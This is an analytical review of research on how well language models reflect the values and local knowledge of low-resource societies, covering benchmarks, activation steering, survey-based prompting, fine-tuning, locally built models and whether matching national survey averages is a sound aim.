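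On the multiple-choice questions in English, AfriqueQwen chose the right option 99.5% of the time, and the largest Llama model 99.0%. Uzor and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching. The models might also recognise facts that they can't recall, as people often do, which would mean that some knowledge is present. But many wrong options may have been too easy to reject. For a proverb about sharing within the extended family, one wrong option was that individual portions must be equal "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Giving the test to people who know nothing about Igbo culture would show how many of the answers can be guessed.

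Only one person rated the answers, and that rater gave each answer identical scores for accuracy and richness, so the two amount to a single measure. Scores close to zero also can't fall much, so the lack of a drop in Igbo doesn't show that these models handle Igbo questions as well as English ones.

### Stronger models and more languages

The more recent models in Romanou, Grandury and colleagues' *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) behave more like Gemini than like the other models in the Igbo test. The benchmark has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, including 32 African ones, mostly from local exams. The researchers had GPT-5.5 translate all the questions into English and sort them by how local the knowledge is. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions about knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices, and on questions whose answers are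 the same everywhere, such as mathematics. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Local knowledge, local language | Local knowledge, English | Universal knowledge, local language | Universal knowledge, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.2 | 63.3 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.0 | 51.0 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
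| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 35.4 | 37.5 | 53.8 |

Gemini does almost 12 points better on local knowledge in the local language than in English. Some of this is probably due to flaws in the English translations, since Gemini also does almost 6 points better in the local language on universal knowledge. But in all five models, switching from English to the local language helps more, or hurts less, on local knowledge than on universal knowledge, by 5 to 10 points. This includes the small Llama model, which does worse in the local language on both. Models seem to have some local knowledge that is easier to bring out in the local language, though translation could also explain part of the difference, because names of local dishes and customs are harder to translate than physics.

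The averages cover many well-documented languages, so they don't show how much this helps a Hausa speaker. Romanou and colleagues also found that models got some regional facts wrong in both languages, and that these facts were concentrated in particular countries. This knowledge is probably missing from the models.

### Steering from the inside

Activation steering is a way to look for unexpressed knowledge without relying on the wording of a prompt. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is the model's internal state at that point. Researchers change this state in four steps:

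1. Write two sets of sentences that differ in one respect, such as questions that begin "I live in Turkey" and the same questions without those words.
2. Run both sets through the model and average the internal states at one layer for each set.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
4. While the model answers a new question, add this vector to its internal state, multiplied by a chosen strength.

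Steering changes the model's internal state from h to h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Suppose each state had only two numbers, and the averages were (0.9, 0.2) for prompts that mention Turkey and (0.4, 0.3) for those that don't. Then v would be the difference between the averages, (0.5, −0.1), and a strength of 2 would add (1.0, −0.2) to the state. In a real model, each state contains thousands of numbers.

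The researchers add the same vector for every question, so it can't contain a separate answer to each one. If a steered model gives correct local details on many different subjects, it must have learned most of them in training. A failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may be poor or applied at the wrong strength.

Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give a simple example of unexpressed knowledge. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange. Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The researchers tested this more widely with questions that had one American and one local answer, about names, cities and other cultural facts. These are the percentages of local answers from Gemma-2-9B:

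| | No country named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 60 | 67 | 90 |
| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 91 |
| Russia | 55 | 74 | 86 |
| Bangladesh | 62 | 78 | 88 |

Bengali has little web text for its number of speakers, yet naming Bangladesh worked about as well as naming France, so knowledge of this kind of fact was clearly present in the model. Steering recovered only part of the improvement from naming the country, but a vector built only from questions about names also helped with cities, so it must capture something more general than names. The vector might have represented little more than "not American", though steering also helped when the options came from several countries.

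Naming the country worked better on these questions, but it also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, which steering largely avoided. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate method that first separates the internal state into features with recognisable meanings, such as olives or British politics. With Gemma-2-9B, steered texts were more culturally faithful than texts from a prompt naming the country in 48% of comparisons, and less faithful in 24%. The steered texts also contained rarer cultural details.

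For Egypt, however, steering alone won five of 25 comparisons and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost five. Khanuja and colleagues don't know why, but the steering vector may have strengthened Egyptian content without clearly identifying Egypt.

Language models judged these comparisons, which is a serious weakness. In the Igbo study, an automated judge agreed closely with the linguist about language quality but rated cultural accuracy far too highly. A judge like this might mistake an invented custom for a rare one. The 22 countries also had to be well documented to be included, and none is in sub-Saharan Africa.

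Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, steered Gemma 4 31B towards Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, using one vector for each country. The unsteered model completed a sentence about the nickname of "this country's" national football team with Australia's Socceroos. The steered model correctly named the Super Eagles, Black Stars, Harambee Stars and Bafana Bafana, respectively.

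Across 40 prompts, 68% to 89% of the steered answers contained material from the intended country, compared with 4% to 8% when the researchers added random vectors. Under a stricter scoring rule, the range was 44% to 62%. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on the same prompts. They also worked only in English and didn't compare steering with naming the country in the prompt. The experiment shows that the model contains a fair amount of information about these countries, but not that steering brings out anything an ordinary prompt wouldn't.

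### Do models work through English?

If models process other languages partly through English, this could help explain why local knowledge goes unexpressed. Much of the evidence for such processing comes from the logit lens, which applies a model's final word-choosing step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2. When the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers gave the English word "flower", and the Chinese word appeared only in later layers. Schut, Gal and Farquhar found in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) that this also happens, mainly with nouns and verbs, when models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Chinese. They also found that steering vectors built from English sentences worked better than vectors built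 from sentences in the language the model was writing.

This needn't matter for values, since little is lost if a model passes through "flower" on the way to a Chinese word. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports a more worrying result, from models trained heavily on Japanese. Their middle layers used a mixture of English and Japanese, and on questions about culture, those layers first leaned towards the culture of the language they were using. A model might therefore start from an American answer and correct it only in its last layers, or not at all.

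But the logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same internal states with several methods. The logit lens detected much more English than a method that compared each state with typical states for each language. Nobody can observe a model's internal language directly, so the study can't show which method is right.

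They also expected instruction tuning, which often uses mostly English data, to make models rely more on English internally, but found little sign of this. This is weak evidence against the idea that instruction tuning in English is why models express Western values in other languages, because the tuning could change a model's values without changing the language it uses internally. The study covered fairly small models and no very low-resource languages.

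There is some evidence that knowledge learned in English is less accessible in low-resource languages. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, found that models' internal representations of these languages differ more from English in structure. In a separate experiment, Said and Shock trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal states for English sentences, to tell whether each was about a city, a language, a food or a landmark. They then applied it to translations in nine African languages and three others. These are some of the results at one of the model's 60 layers, with chance at 25%:

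| Language | Correct |
|---|---|
| Danish | 71% |
| Swahili | 61% |
| Finnish | 55% |
| Amharic | 54% |
| Hausa | 44% |
| Igbo | 33% |
| Yoruba | 26% |

What the classifier learned from English was useful in Swahili but almost useless in Yoruba. The model could still hold the same information about Yoruba sentences in a different form. Differences in tokenization and errors in the machine translations, which nobody checked independently, could also have affected the results.

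### Local references are not local values

Most of these experiments tested whether models mention the right local details and didn't test whether they express local opinions. A steered story could be set in Lagos and have a Nigerian heroine who eats jollof rice for dinner but makes every decision as a Californian would. A model's knowledge that Nigeria's football team is called the Super Eagles is also weak evidence that it knows how much Nigerians trust their courts.

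A model's values can also move towards a country's without any local knowledge. Dang and colleagues steered three small models along the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They built each steering vector by pairing the same dilemma with opposing choices, such as a traditional and a secular one, without mentioning any country. They then chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the survey position of Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. The information about each country therefore came from the survey, not from the model. Combining steering with a persona brought the models closer still, but the persona itself included a summary of survey answers.

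The steering was also imprecise. When the researchers moved a model along one axis, it also moved 72% to 81% as far along the other, depending on the model. The axes are also correlated among real countries (0.47), so the models may have learned a real pattern. But if countries vary about equally on both axes, the link is stronger in the models than among real countries. This link makes it hard to steer a model towards the values of a society that is, for example, very secular but puts little weight on self-expression.

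In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards 12 Chinese social values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They wrote dilemmas based on reports in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Each dilemma had one choice that upheld a value and another that put something else first, often personal gain. Steering vectors built from the Chinese dilemmas also increased support for these values in English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish.

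This suggests that models represent these values in a partly similar way across languages, which would help with languages that have too little text to build their own vectors. But all six languages tested are well documented. The vectors may also have made the models more public-spirited rather than more Chinese. Even before steering, Qwen3-8B scored 89 out of 100 for supporting these values in Chinese and 94 in English. The researchers didn't compare the answers with those of Chinese people, so a higher score means more agreement with an official list of values, not a closer match to the population.

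None of these studies built a steering vector from the culture of a low-resource society and then compared the model's answers with a survey of that society's people. The evidence that models have unexpressed knowledge of such societies is therefore mostly about facts.

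## What corrects the model better than a cue?

Adding a population's real survey answers to the prompt usually brings a model's answers closer to that population's than naming the country does, and it often helps most for the populations the model matched worst. Further training can also help, but less consistently. Models built in a country are not reliably closer to its people than large general models are. The best methods all need surveys or text from the society, so they are hardest to use for societies with little of either, where they would help most.

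### Adding survey answers to the prompt

Jian and colleagues expanded the short personas in their 59-country test with facts about what people in each group think. For each survey question, a program chose three other questions from the World Values Survey, looked up how the same group had answered them, and put the results in the prompt. For example, the question of how important family is to a young Ethiopian came after a statement that this person was 100% likely to call religion very important.

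Choosing the three questions is called retrieval, and the researchers tried four ways of doing it:

- Word matching picks questions that share words with the one the model has to answer, using a standard formula called BM25.
- Embedding picks questions that produce a similar internal state in the model.
- Rewriting works like embedding, but the model first writes a short reflection on the question, and the program searches with the question and the reflection together.
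- The academic method picks questions whose main concepts often appear together in scholarly publications.

The table shows results for two of the nine models. Unevenness is Jian and colleagues' measure of how much accuracy varies between countries, so lower is better.

| Added information | GLM-4-9B, accuracy | GLM-4-9B, unevenness | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
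| None | 0.739 | 0.0486 | 0.539 | 0.0446 |
| Word matching | 0.768 | 0.0255 | 0.608 | 0.0400 |
| Embedding | 0.754 | 0.0278 | 0.620 | 0.0373 |
| Rewriting | 0.774 | 0.0259 | 0.573 | 0.0716 |
| Academic method | 0.753 | 0.0344 | 0.601 | 0.0429 |

Word matching nearly halved GLM-4-9B's unevenness by raising the scores of the lowest-scoring countries. The worst country's score works out at about 0.66 before and 0.71 after, while the best country's stayed at about 0.80. Word matching also raised the average accuracy of every other model except Llama-2-7B, which became more even but less accurate.

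Rewriting widened the gap between countries for Qwen2.5-7B. Average accuracy rose a little, but the gains went to countries the model already simulated fairly well. Accuracy for the best country rose from about 0.60 to 0.65, while accuracy for the worst stayed at about 0.50. When the model simulated Mexicans' answers about trusting people of another nationality, word matching moved its answers towards the real ones, and rewriting moved them back towards its original answer of "trust somewhat".

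Jian and colleagues suggest that a model that rewrites the question brings in its own assumptions and then finds information that confirms them. This can only be part of the explanation, because rewriting changes which questions the program picks but not the answers, which still come from real Mexicans. Perhaps rewriting leads the program to pick less informative questions for the countries the model knows least about. Rewriting is risky but does not always fail, since it worked well for GLM-4-9B. Plain word matching was more dependable and takes less computation.

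Word matching helped on the International Social Survey Programme as well as the World Values Survey. Across the 20 countries in the former, it raised average accuracy from 0.598 to 0.648 and cut average unevenness from about 0.040 to 0.024.

However, these gains are probably somewhat too large. The answers in the prompt come from the same respondents as the answers the model has to predict, and some groups contain as few as 11 people. If those 11 happen to be unusually religious, their answers in the prompt will reflect that, and the model can score better by matching the sample even if the sample doesn't represent the wider group. The same problem would affect the test in which Liu and colleagues gave models a population's answers to five questions, but much less, because those populations were whole countries.

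### Personas built from people's values

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) drew real respondents at random from a country's survey data and turned each of their answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into a short written description. For example, a respondent who rates God as extremely important might become a persona for whom faith is central. The model then answered new survey questions as each persona, and the researchers averaged the results.

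The test covered 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in ten countries and territories. Nine of these, including Ghana, Jordan, Moldova and Japan, lie at the outer edges of the map, where models that drift towards an average do worst, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. For comparison, the models also answered as a typical human, as a typical person from the country, and as personas with a given age, sex and education.

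With these simpler prompts, the models did fairly well for the United Kingdom and much worse for underrepresented countries. The personas built from values had the smallest error for most combinations of model and country. They helped most for underrepresented countries such as Ghana, and so substantially narrowed the gap with the United Kingdom.

Adding the person's nationality made a large difference to the demographic personas but only a modest one to the personas built from values. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from the survey and little from what the model knows about the country. This helps societies with little text, because the model doesn't need to have read much about Ghanaians if the prompt describes what they value. Descriptions in words also worked much better than the same answers listed as examples, so Jian and colleagues' method might improve if the program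 described a group's views instead of listing percentages.

Some test questions are close to the ones used to build the personas. Someone for whom God is extremely important will almost certainly say that religion is important in life, so a model can predict that answer without knowing anything about Jordan. Answers to other test questions, such as those on confidence in the courts and the police, are much harder to infer from a persona. The average error covers both kinds of question, so it may exaggerate how well the method would work on the subjects where naming a country fails.

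The models' answers also varied too little, even with many different personas. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers, but this also tends to pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this by changing the probability p of each option, whose position on the scale is r, to

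q ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

T is the temperature, and β is set to keep the average unchanged. Suppose a model gives three options, numbered 1 to 3, probabilities of 4%, 64% and 32%, for an average of 2.28. A temperature of 2 alone would lower the average to 2.23. With the correction, the probabilities become 11%, 50% and 39%, and the average stays at 2.28. The method made the spread of answers much closer to that of real people. But it can't correct a wrong average, and choosing the temperature required people's answers to other questions.

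### Further training on local text

Continued pretraining is the most obvious remedy for a lack of local text. Developers train an existing model further on text in one language, which should improve how well it handles the language and what it knows about the people who speak it. Jian and colleagues tested six versions of Llama-2-7B that other developers had trained further on English and one other language, either Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. They gave these models and the original the same instruction tuning, so only the continued pretraining differed.

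Average accuracy rose for all six languages, but the gains were small and uneven. In Arabic it rose by about 1.6% of its original value. It rose 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt but fell 1.2% for Jordan, although the same text was added for all three. Accuracy also fell on some survey questions in languages where the average improved. The researchers think the Arabic text may have been more relevant to some countries than others.

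None of this shows what would happen with Hausa or Amharic, since even Serbian is above the 0.1% threshold. A low-resource language might gain more because the model has seen so little of it, or less because there is little text to add apart from translations.

Preference training, which adjusts a model towards the replies that people or another model preferred, did no better. Jian and colleagues trained five models with two such methods, using choices made by people or by GPT. Most of the resulting models were no more accurate than before, and many were less even. For example, Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.627 to between 0.533 and 0.579. Training on human choices usually did less damage than training on GPT's.

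This is weak evidence against preference training for local values, because the choices were about which reply was more helpful or less harmful in general, and nobody asked Kenyans which reply suited Kenya. The *CARE* experiment did use preferences about local culture, and it produced modest improvements.

The training experiments also expose a weakness in the accuracy score. Depending on the training, versions of Llama-2-7B scored from 0.60 to 0.83, a wider range than that of the nine original models. Versions of one small model from 2023 are unlikely to differ so much in their knowledge of 59 countries. More likely, they differ in how widely they spread their probabilities. If a population divides 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% between four options, a model with no knowledge of that population can score 0.83 by giving each option 25%. A model can therefore improve its score by becoming less certain.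 This could also explain part of the benefit of adding survey answers, because a prompt full of percentages may lead the model to spread its probabilities more evenly. Comparing each score with that of an even split, as Hu and colleagues did in their benchmark, would show how much of the score reflects knowledge.

### Training on survey norms and stories

Other researchers have used survey answers to train the model instead of putting them in the prompt. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and changes so that it produces more of the rewarded kind. The method has four steps:

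1. Select 62 WVS questions on which countries clearly disagree.
2. Turn each country's most common answer into a statement, such as that Turks agree that work should always come first.
3. Sort the statements into eight subjects, and have the model answer new questions related to one of them.
4. Have GPT-4o mini compare each answer with the country's statements on that subject, and give it +1 if it supports one of them, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it does neither.

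They trained a small Qwen model on nine countries, either separately or together. The comparison method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to copy example answers. The table shows accuracy on the WVS, using the same kind of scale as Jian and colleagues, multiplied by 100.

| | Untrained | Copying answers, nine countries | CultureRL, one country | CultureRL, nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
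| Bangladesh | 69.6 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Iraq | 70.8 | 77.8 | 86.4 | 83.8 |
| United States | 74.4 | 80.7 | 76.7 | 84.7 |
| Low-resource group | 71.7 | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| High-resource group | 73.1 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 82.9 |

The low-resource group gained more than the high-resource group, though the two started only 1.4 points apart. Copying answers from all nine countries, a much simpler method, produced about two thirds of the low-resource group's gain.

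The label "low-resource" also fits the group only loosely. The group's scores are the averages for Argentina, Bangladesh, Iraq and Turkey, and only Bengali, among their main languages, has little text for its number of speakers.

A bigger problem is that the training norms and the test both come from the WVS, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Two other tests are more independent. On Hofstede's questionnaire, training on all nine countries cut the model's distance from Bangladesh from 245 to 91. But in a test of recognising offensive or biased text in Bengali, training on Bangladesh alone raised the score only from 45.6 to 48.5, and training on all nine countries lowered it to 43.6. In Arabic, both kinds of training raised the score from 37.2 to about 49. The model therefore learned to answer questionnaires more like people in Bangladesh, the country with the least text, without clearly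 getting better at a task that requires it to understand what they write.

The reward also depends on GPT-4o mini's judgements. These matched human labels on 81% of 101 answers, but the check covered only Chinese norms. Nobody knows whether the model judges Iraqi or Bangladeshi norms as accurately.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Surveys to Narratives* whether survey answers are enough to teach a model how a culture differs from others. They trained a separate adapter (a small set of additional parameters) for each of ten cultures, including Arabic-speaking countries and Bangladesh. They then tested each adapter on recognising offensive text from all ten cultures. If the training had worked as intended, the Korean adapter would have done best on Korean texts, and likewise for the other cultures.

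Llama-3.1-8B showed no such pattern when trained on survey data alone. Training raised the base model's score out of 100 from 12 to 17 for Arabic and from 17 to 22 for Bengali. But the version already trained to follow instructions gained less than half a point in each, and its average over all ten cultures fell. Training also roughly halved that version's share of unusable replies. Adilazuarda and colleagues reasonably conclude that the survey data mainly taught the models to answer in the right format.

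They then added two kinds of narrative, Wikipedia articles about each culture and short etiquette scenarios from the NormAd dataset. To measure how distinct the cultures stayed, they divided each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter achieved there, then averaged the results. A value of 1 means every culture's own adapter scored highest on that culture.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
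|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and scenarios | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Only the scenarios made cultures more distinct, though Adilazuarda and colleagues say that narratives consistently do. Adding Wikipedia to the survey made almost no difference, and combining all three kinds of data worked about as well as the survey alone, or worse. Perhaps scenarios help because they show how people act on their values, while encyclopedia articles mostly describe festivals and history. The study measured how well models recognise offence, so it can't show whether scenarios would also bring models' survey answers closer to people's.

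Simulated conversations are another source of training data. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) had models role-play social situations, then trained models on the conversations. This improved the match with people's values, but the test countries were the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan, which all have plenty of online text. A model would have much less to draw on to simulate an argument between neighbours in rural Ethiopia.

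### Do locally built models do better?

Several countries and companies have built models for local languages, partly in the hope that the models will reflect local values, but the evidence so far is mostly disappointing.

Wedgwood and colleagues compared three such models with the four large ones in their main test. Jais is built for Arabic, Airavata for Hindi, and YandexGPT for Russian. The table shows how much closer the prediction cue brought each model to people's answers:

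| | Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model | −0.022 (Jais) | 0.031 (Airavata) | 0.010 (YandexGPT) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.114 | 0.093 | 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.088 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.023 |

Airavata roughly matched Claude, and YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 when both role-played a Russian (0.020 against 0.012). Jais did worse than all the large models, with every country cue.

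This comparison is unfair to the local models in two ways. They are far smaller, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may reflect their size more than their origin. The score also measures improvement over a model's own default, which puts Jais at a disadvantage if its default answers were already closer to Jordanians'. The remaining gap between a model's answers and Jordanians' would be a better test of whether an Arab user should choose Jais.

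Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Fluent but Foreign*. They compared six models built for India with six global ones, mostly of similar size, and measured how closely each matched Indians' values. The tests included the Inglehart-Welzel map and 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. The Indian models were no closer to Indians than the global ones. Some were further away than the global models they were built from. An average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the Indian models.

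The same happened in actual use. When 115 Indians wrote short texts about subjects such as their favourite festival, suggestions from both an Indian model and a global model made the writing more Western or exotic. Agarwal and colleagues blame a lack of text rooted in Indian culture, especially in pretraining. That is plausible, since many local models are global models that were trained further in a local language after they had already acquired values. But they didn't train a model on such text to see whether it would solve the problem.

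China is a useful comparison because its developers have plenty of text and money, and its government requires their models to embody socialist values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries. They used a 36-item questionnaire about moral intuitions and 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. On both sets of questions, all 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones.

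On the WVS questions, similarity could range from −1 to 1. The models were about 0.30 closer to Americans than to Chinese people, and this difference was only 0.03 smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in a population's language raised a model's similarity to that population by about 0.04, and so did telling the model that it was a citizen of the country. The main WVS comparison excluded five models that refused some of the questions. It covered only moral questions, so Chinese models may be closer to Chinese people on other subjects. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a model has a country's values because a company there built it. Chinese developers presumably also train on a lot of English text, which may be one reason their models differed so little from the others.

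*NileChat* (2025) reports more encouraging results, and seems to be the only value test of a model built for African countries. It adapted a model to Egypt and Morocco using many kinds of text that a stronger model wrote as personas with local values. The adapted model was closer to Moroccans' survey answers than the original model on every subject except religion and an index of postmaterialism. For Egypt, the exceptions were political participation and the same index. Some other Arabic models, including an earlier Jais model, did slightly better than the adapted model on certain subjects. The failure on religion in Morocco is odd, because religion is usually the easiest subject to get right.

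Unlike most developers of local models, *NileChat*'s developers trained it on values as well as language. Many developers don't even test for values. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), which presents a model for seven Southeast Asian languages, tests culture mainly with the SEA-NLI questions described earlier, now without answer options. These questions test local knowledge, not values.

### When there is no local survey

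The methods that work best need information that the least documented societies lack. Adding survey answers, building personas and training on norms all require a survey. Even in their test of activation steering, Dang and colleagues used survey positions to choose how strongly to steer the model. Continued pretraining requires text, and preference training for local values requires local people to judge the replies.

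The surveys have large gaps. Rystrøm and colleagues report that the World Values Survey and its European counterpart together cover 92 countries, less than half the world's total. Liu and colleagues count just over 50 translations of the latest questionnaire, so most of the world's 7,000 languages have none.

An old survey may still help. The latest wave of the WVS didn't include Ghana, so Abels and colleagues must have used answers from an earlier one. Ghana was still among the countries that gained most. But they also tested the models against these older answers, so their result doesn't show how well the personas would match Ghanaians today.

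A new survey could also be fairly small. In the same study, the error fell quickly as the researchers added the first few personas and then levelled off, which makes sense statistically. If answers on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 100 randomly chosen people will be within about 0.06 of the population's average 95% of the time. A short questionnaire and 100 interviews might therefore be enough to correct a model for a society that no international survey covers.

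The difficulty is getting a random sample. Interviewing 100 students in the capital would be easy, but would leave out much the same people as the web does. Reaching villages without roads or phone coverage costs far more per person, however few people the researchers need. The model is also only useful for questions that weren't in the survey, because the respondents' own answers are better for those that were.

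Another option is to borrow data from a similar society. Researchers already use Kenya's Hofstede scores for Uganda, for example. The evidence on how large the error would be is indirect and mixed.

Jian and colleagues compared real groups that differed only in their country, such as young women in two countries, and found an average divergence of 0.478. Groups that differed only in sex had an average divergence of 0.214. If these figures are on the same scale as the accuracy scores, borrowing answers from a randomly chosen country would give an accuracy of about 0.52, slightly worse than the weakest of the nine models. This rough estimate is too low for a well-chosen neighbour, whose answers should be much closer than a random country's. Chance variation in both groups' answers also makes small groups look more different than they are.

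*Randomness, Not Representation* found that people from other countries were better stand-ins for a population than models told to answer like it. *Fluent but Foreign* found something similar when Americans stood in for Indians, even though the United States is not India's closest neighbour. If these results hold more widely, a developer with no data from a country might do better to start from a neighbour's survey than from a model's imitation of the country.

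Societies that share a language can still differ. The same Arabic text improved the model's results for Morocco but slightly worsened them for Jordan, and Algerians and Saudis gave different answers to the same Arabic questionnaire about everyday norms. A developer would probably do better to match countries on religion, income and history as well, but would have to guess how much each matters.

Training on several societies at once might also help one that has little data of its own. In the *CultureRL* experiment, a model trained on all nine countries together matched the survey answers of eight of them more closely than models trained on each country separately. But the combined training also used nine times as many examples, so it is unclear whether the model improved on Bangladesh because of data about Iraq and Turkey or just because it had more practice at answering. Every country in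 the test also contributed its own survey norms. Researchers never replaced a country's own data with a neighbour's in any of these experiments, so the results can't show how wrong a model would be about Chad if its developers relied on answers from Nigeria or Libya.

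## Is a closer match to local survey answers the right aim?

Matching local survey answers more closely is the right aim when someone wants to know what a population thinks. It is a poor aim for advice, because the person asking may disagree with their neighbours, and an even poorer basis for the views a model expresses as its own. Surveys such as the World Values Survey also measure what people believe, not what they want a chatbot to say.

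### The case for matching

Leaving a model alone isn't neutral. A user in Addis Ababa who gives no cultural cue gets the default profile, which no Ethiopian chose and which is much closer to Dutch or American opinion than to Ethiopian opinion. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites a growing number of studies in which models influenced what users believe, so the views reflected in a default that reaches millions of people could gradually spread.

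Kazemi and colleagues make the case most forcefully. They argue that as governments move services to chatbots, speakers of small languages will have to switch to a dominant language or go without those services. They compare this to colonisation, because the dominant language is often the coloniser's, and point to unease in Paraguay about losing Guarani. But this is mainly an argument for models that work well in Guarani, and a chatbot could speak perfect Guarani while still expressing American views on divorce.

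A second argument is that users should be able to choose a perspective other than the default. A German who asks for a German perspective can get a fairly accurate one, while a Nigerian who asks for a Nigerian one may get a poor imitation. This argument holds even if every user should get the same default, because it requires only that a perspective be accurate when someone asks for it.

### What a national average hides

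Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a model's default answer to a question is 0.8, while 80% of a country's people answer 0.2 and the other 20% answer 0.8. The national average is 0.32. If a cue moves the model's answer to 0.32, the model scores perfectly against that average, but its answer no longer matches anyone's, including the 20% it used to match.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a Ghent University study from August 2026, shows how much these differences matter. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 47 questions about values and opinions without indicating a country. They then compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people in the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. A score of 1 means that a model and a person agree on every question.

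| Groups compared | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians (the best and worst matched countries) | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People who feel most and least comfortable on their income | 0.039 |

The models also matched more educated people and less religious people better. More surprisingly, the lightest internet users were among the best matched, along with the heaviest. The gap between people who write online and everyone else may therefore matter less in Europe than elsewhere.

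Country still matters a great deal. Reweighting every country to have the same social make-up barely changed the differences between them. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how well a model matched individuals, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined. But country and those characteristics together explained only 28% to 43%, so most of the variation was between people who would get the same cue about country, age, religion and income. On 21 questions about more abstract values, country explained much less for six of the ten models.

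These results describe the models' defaults, so they can't show whether a country cue helps or harms minorities. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) offers a hint from a test in five languages. People within each country differed widely, but the models' responses leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values in every language except Hindi, in which some models switched to traditional and survival values instead. That switch may suit many Hindi speakers, but it doesn't reproduce the disagreement among them.

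Nationality may also be the wrong group to name. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for Google that asked 5,629 people in 13 countries which three parts of their identity mattered most to their culture. Overall, 48% chose religion or tradition and 36% chose nationality. In Nigeria, 70% chose ethnicity or tribe and 27% chose nationality, so a prompt such as "I am from Nigeria" leaves out a part of identity that many Nigerians consider among the most important.

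A national average is still useful, because it will usually be closer than an American average to the views of most people in the country. A model can also avoid much of the problem by reporting how opinion is divided, for example that about four in five people disapprove, instead of answering as a single typical citizen.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

Some scores reward stereotypes. Suppose 80% of a population say religion is very important and 20% say it is not at all important, and researchers score each answer separately, as Wedgwood and colleagues did. A model that plays everyone as devout is on average 0.20 away from the real answers. A model that plays 80% of people as devout and 20% as indifferent, exactly like the real population, gets a worse average of 0.32. Scores that compare the whole distribution of answers don't have this flaw.

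Wedgwood and colleagues also cite the 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, who found that naming a country could lead a model to justify its answers with stereotypes. A multiple-choice score would not reflect these justifications, because it depends only on the option chosen.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, explain why stereotypes are likely. People seldom state their identity when they write online, and text that mentions "a blind person" is often written by someone sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore imitate how sighted people imagine blind people. When they had GPT-4 answer as a person with impaired vision, its answer about immigration began with regret that it couldn't see the crowds at the border.

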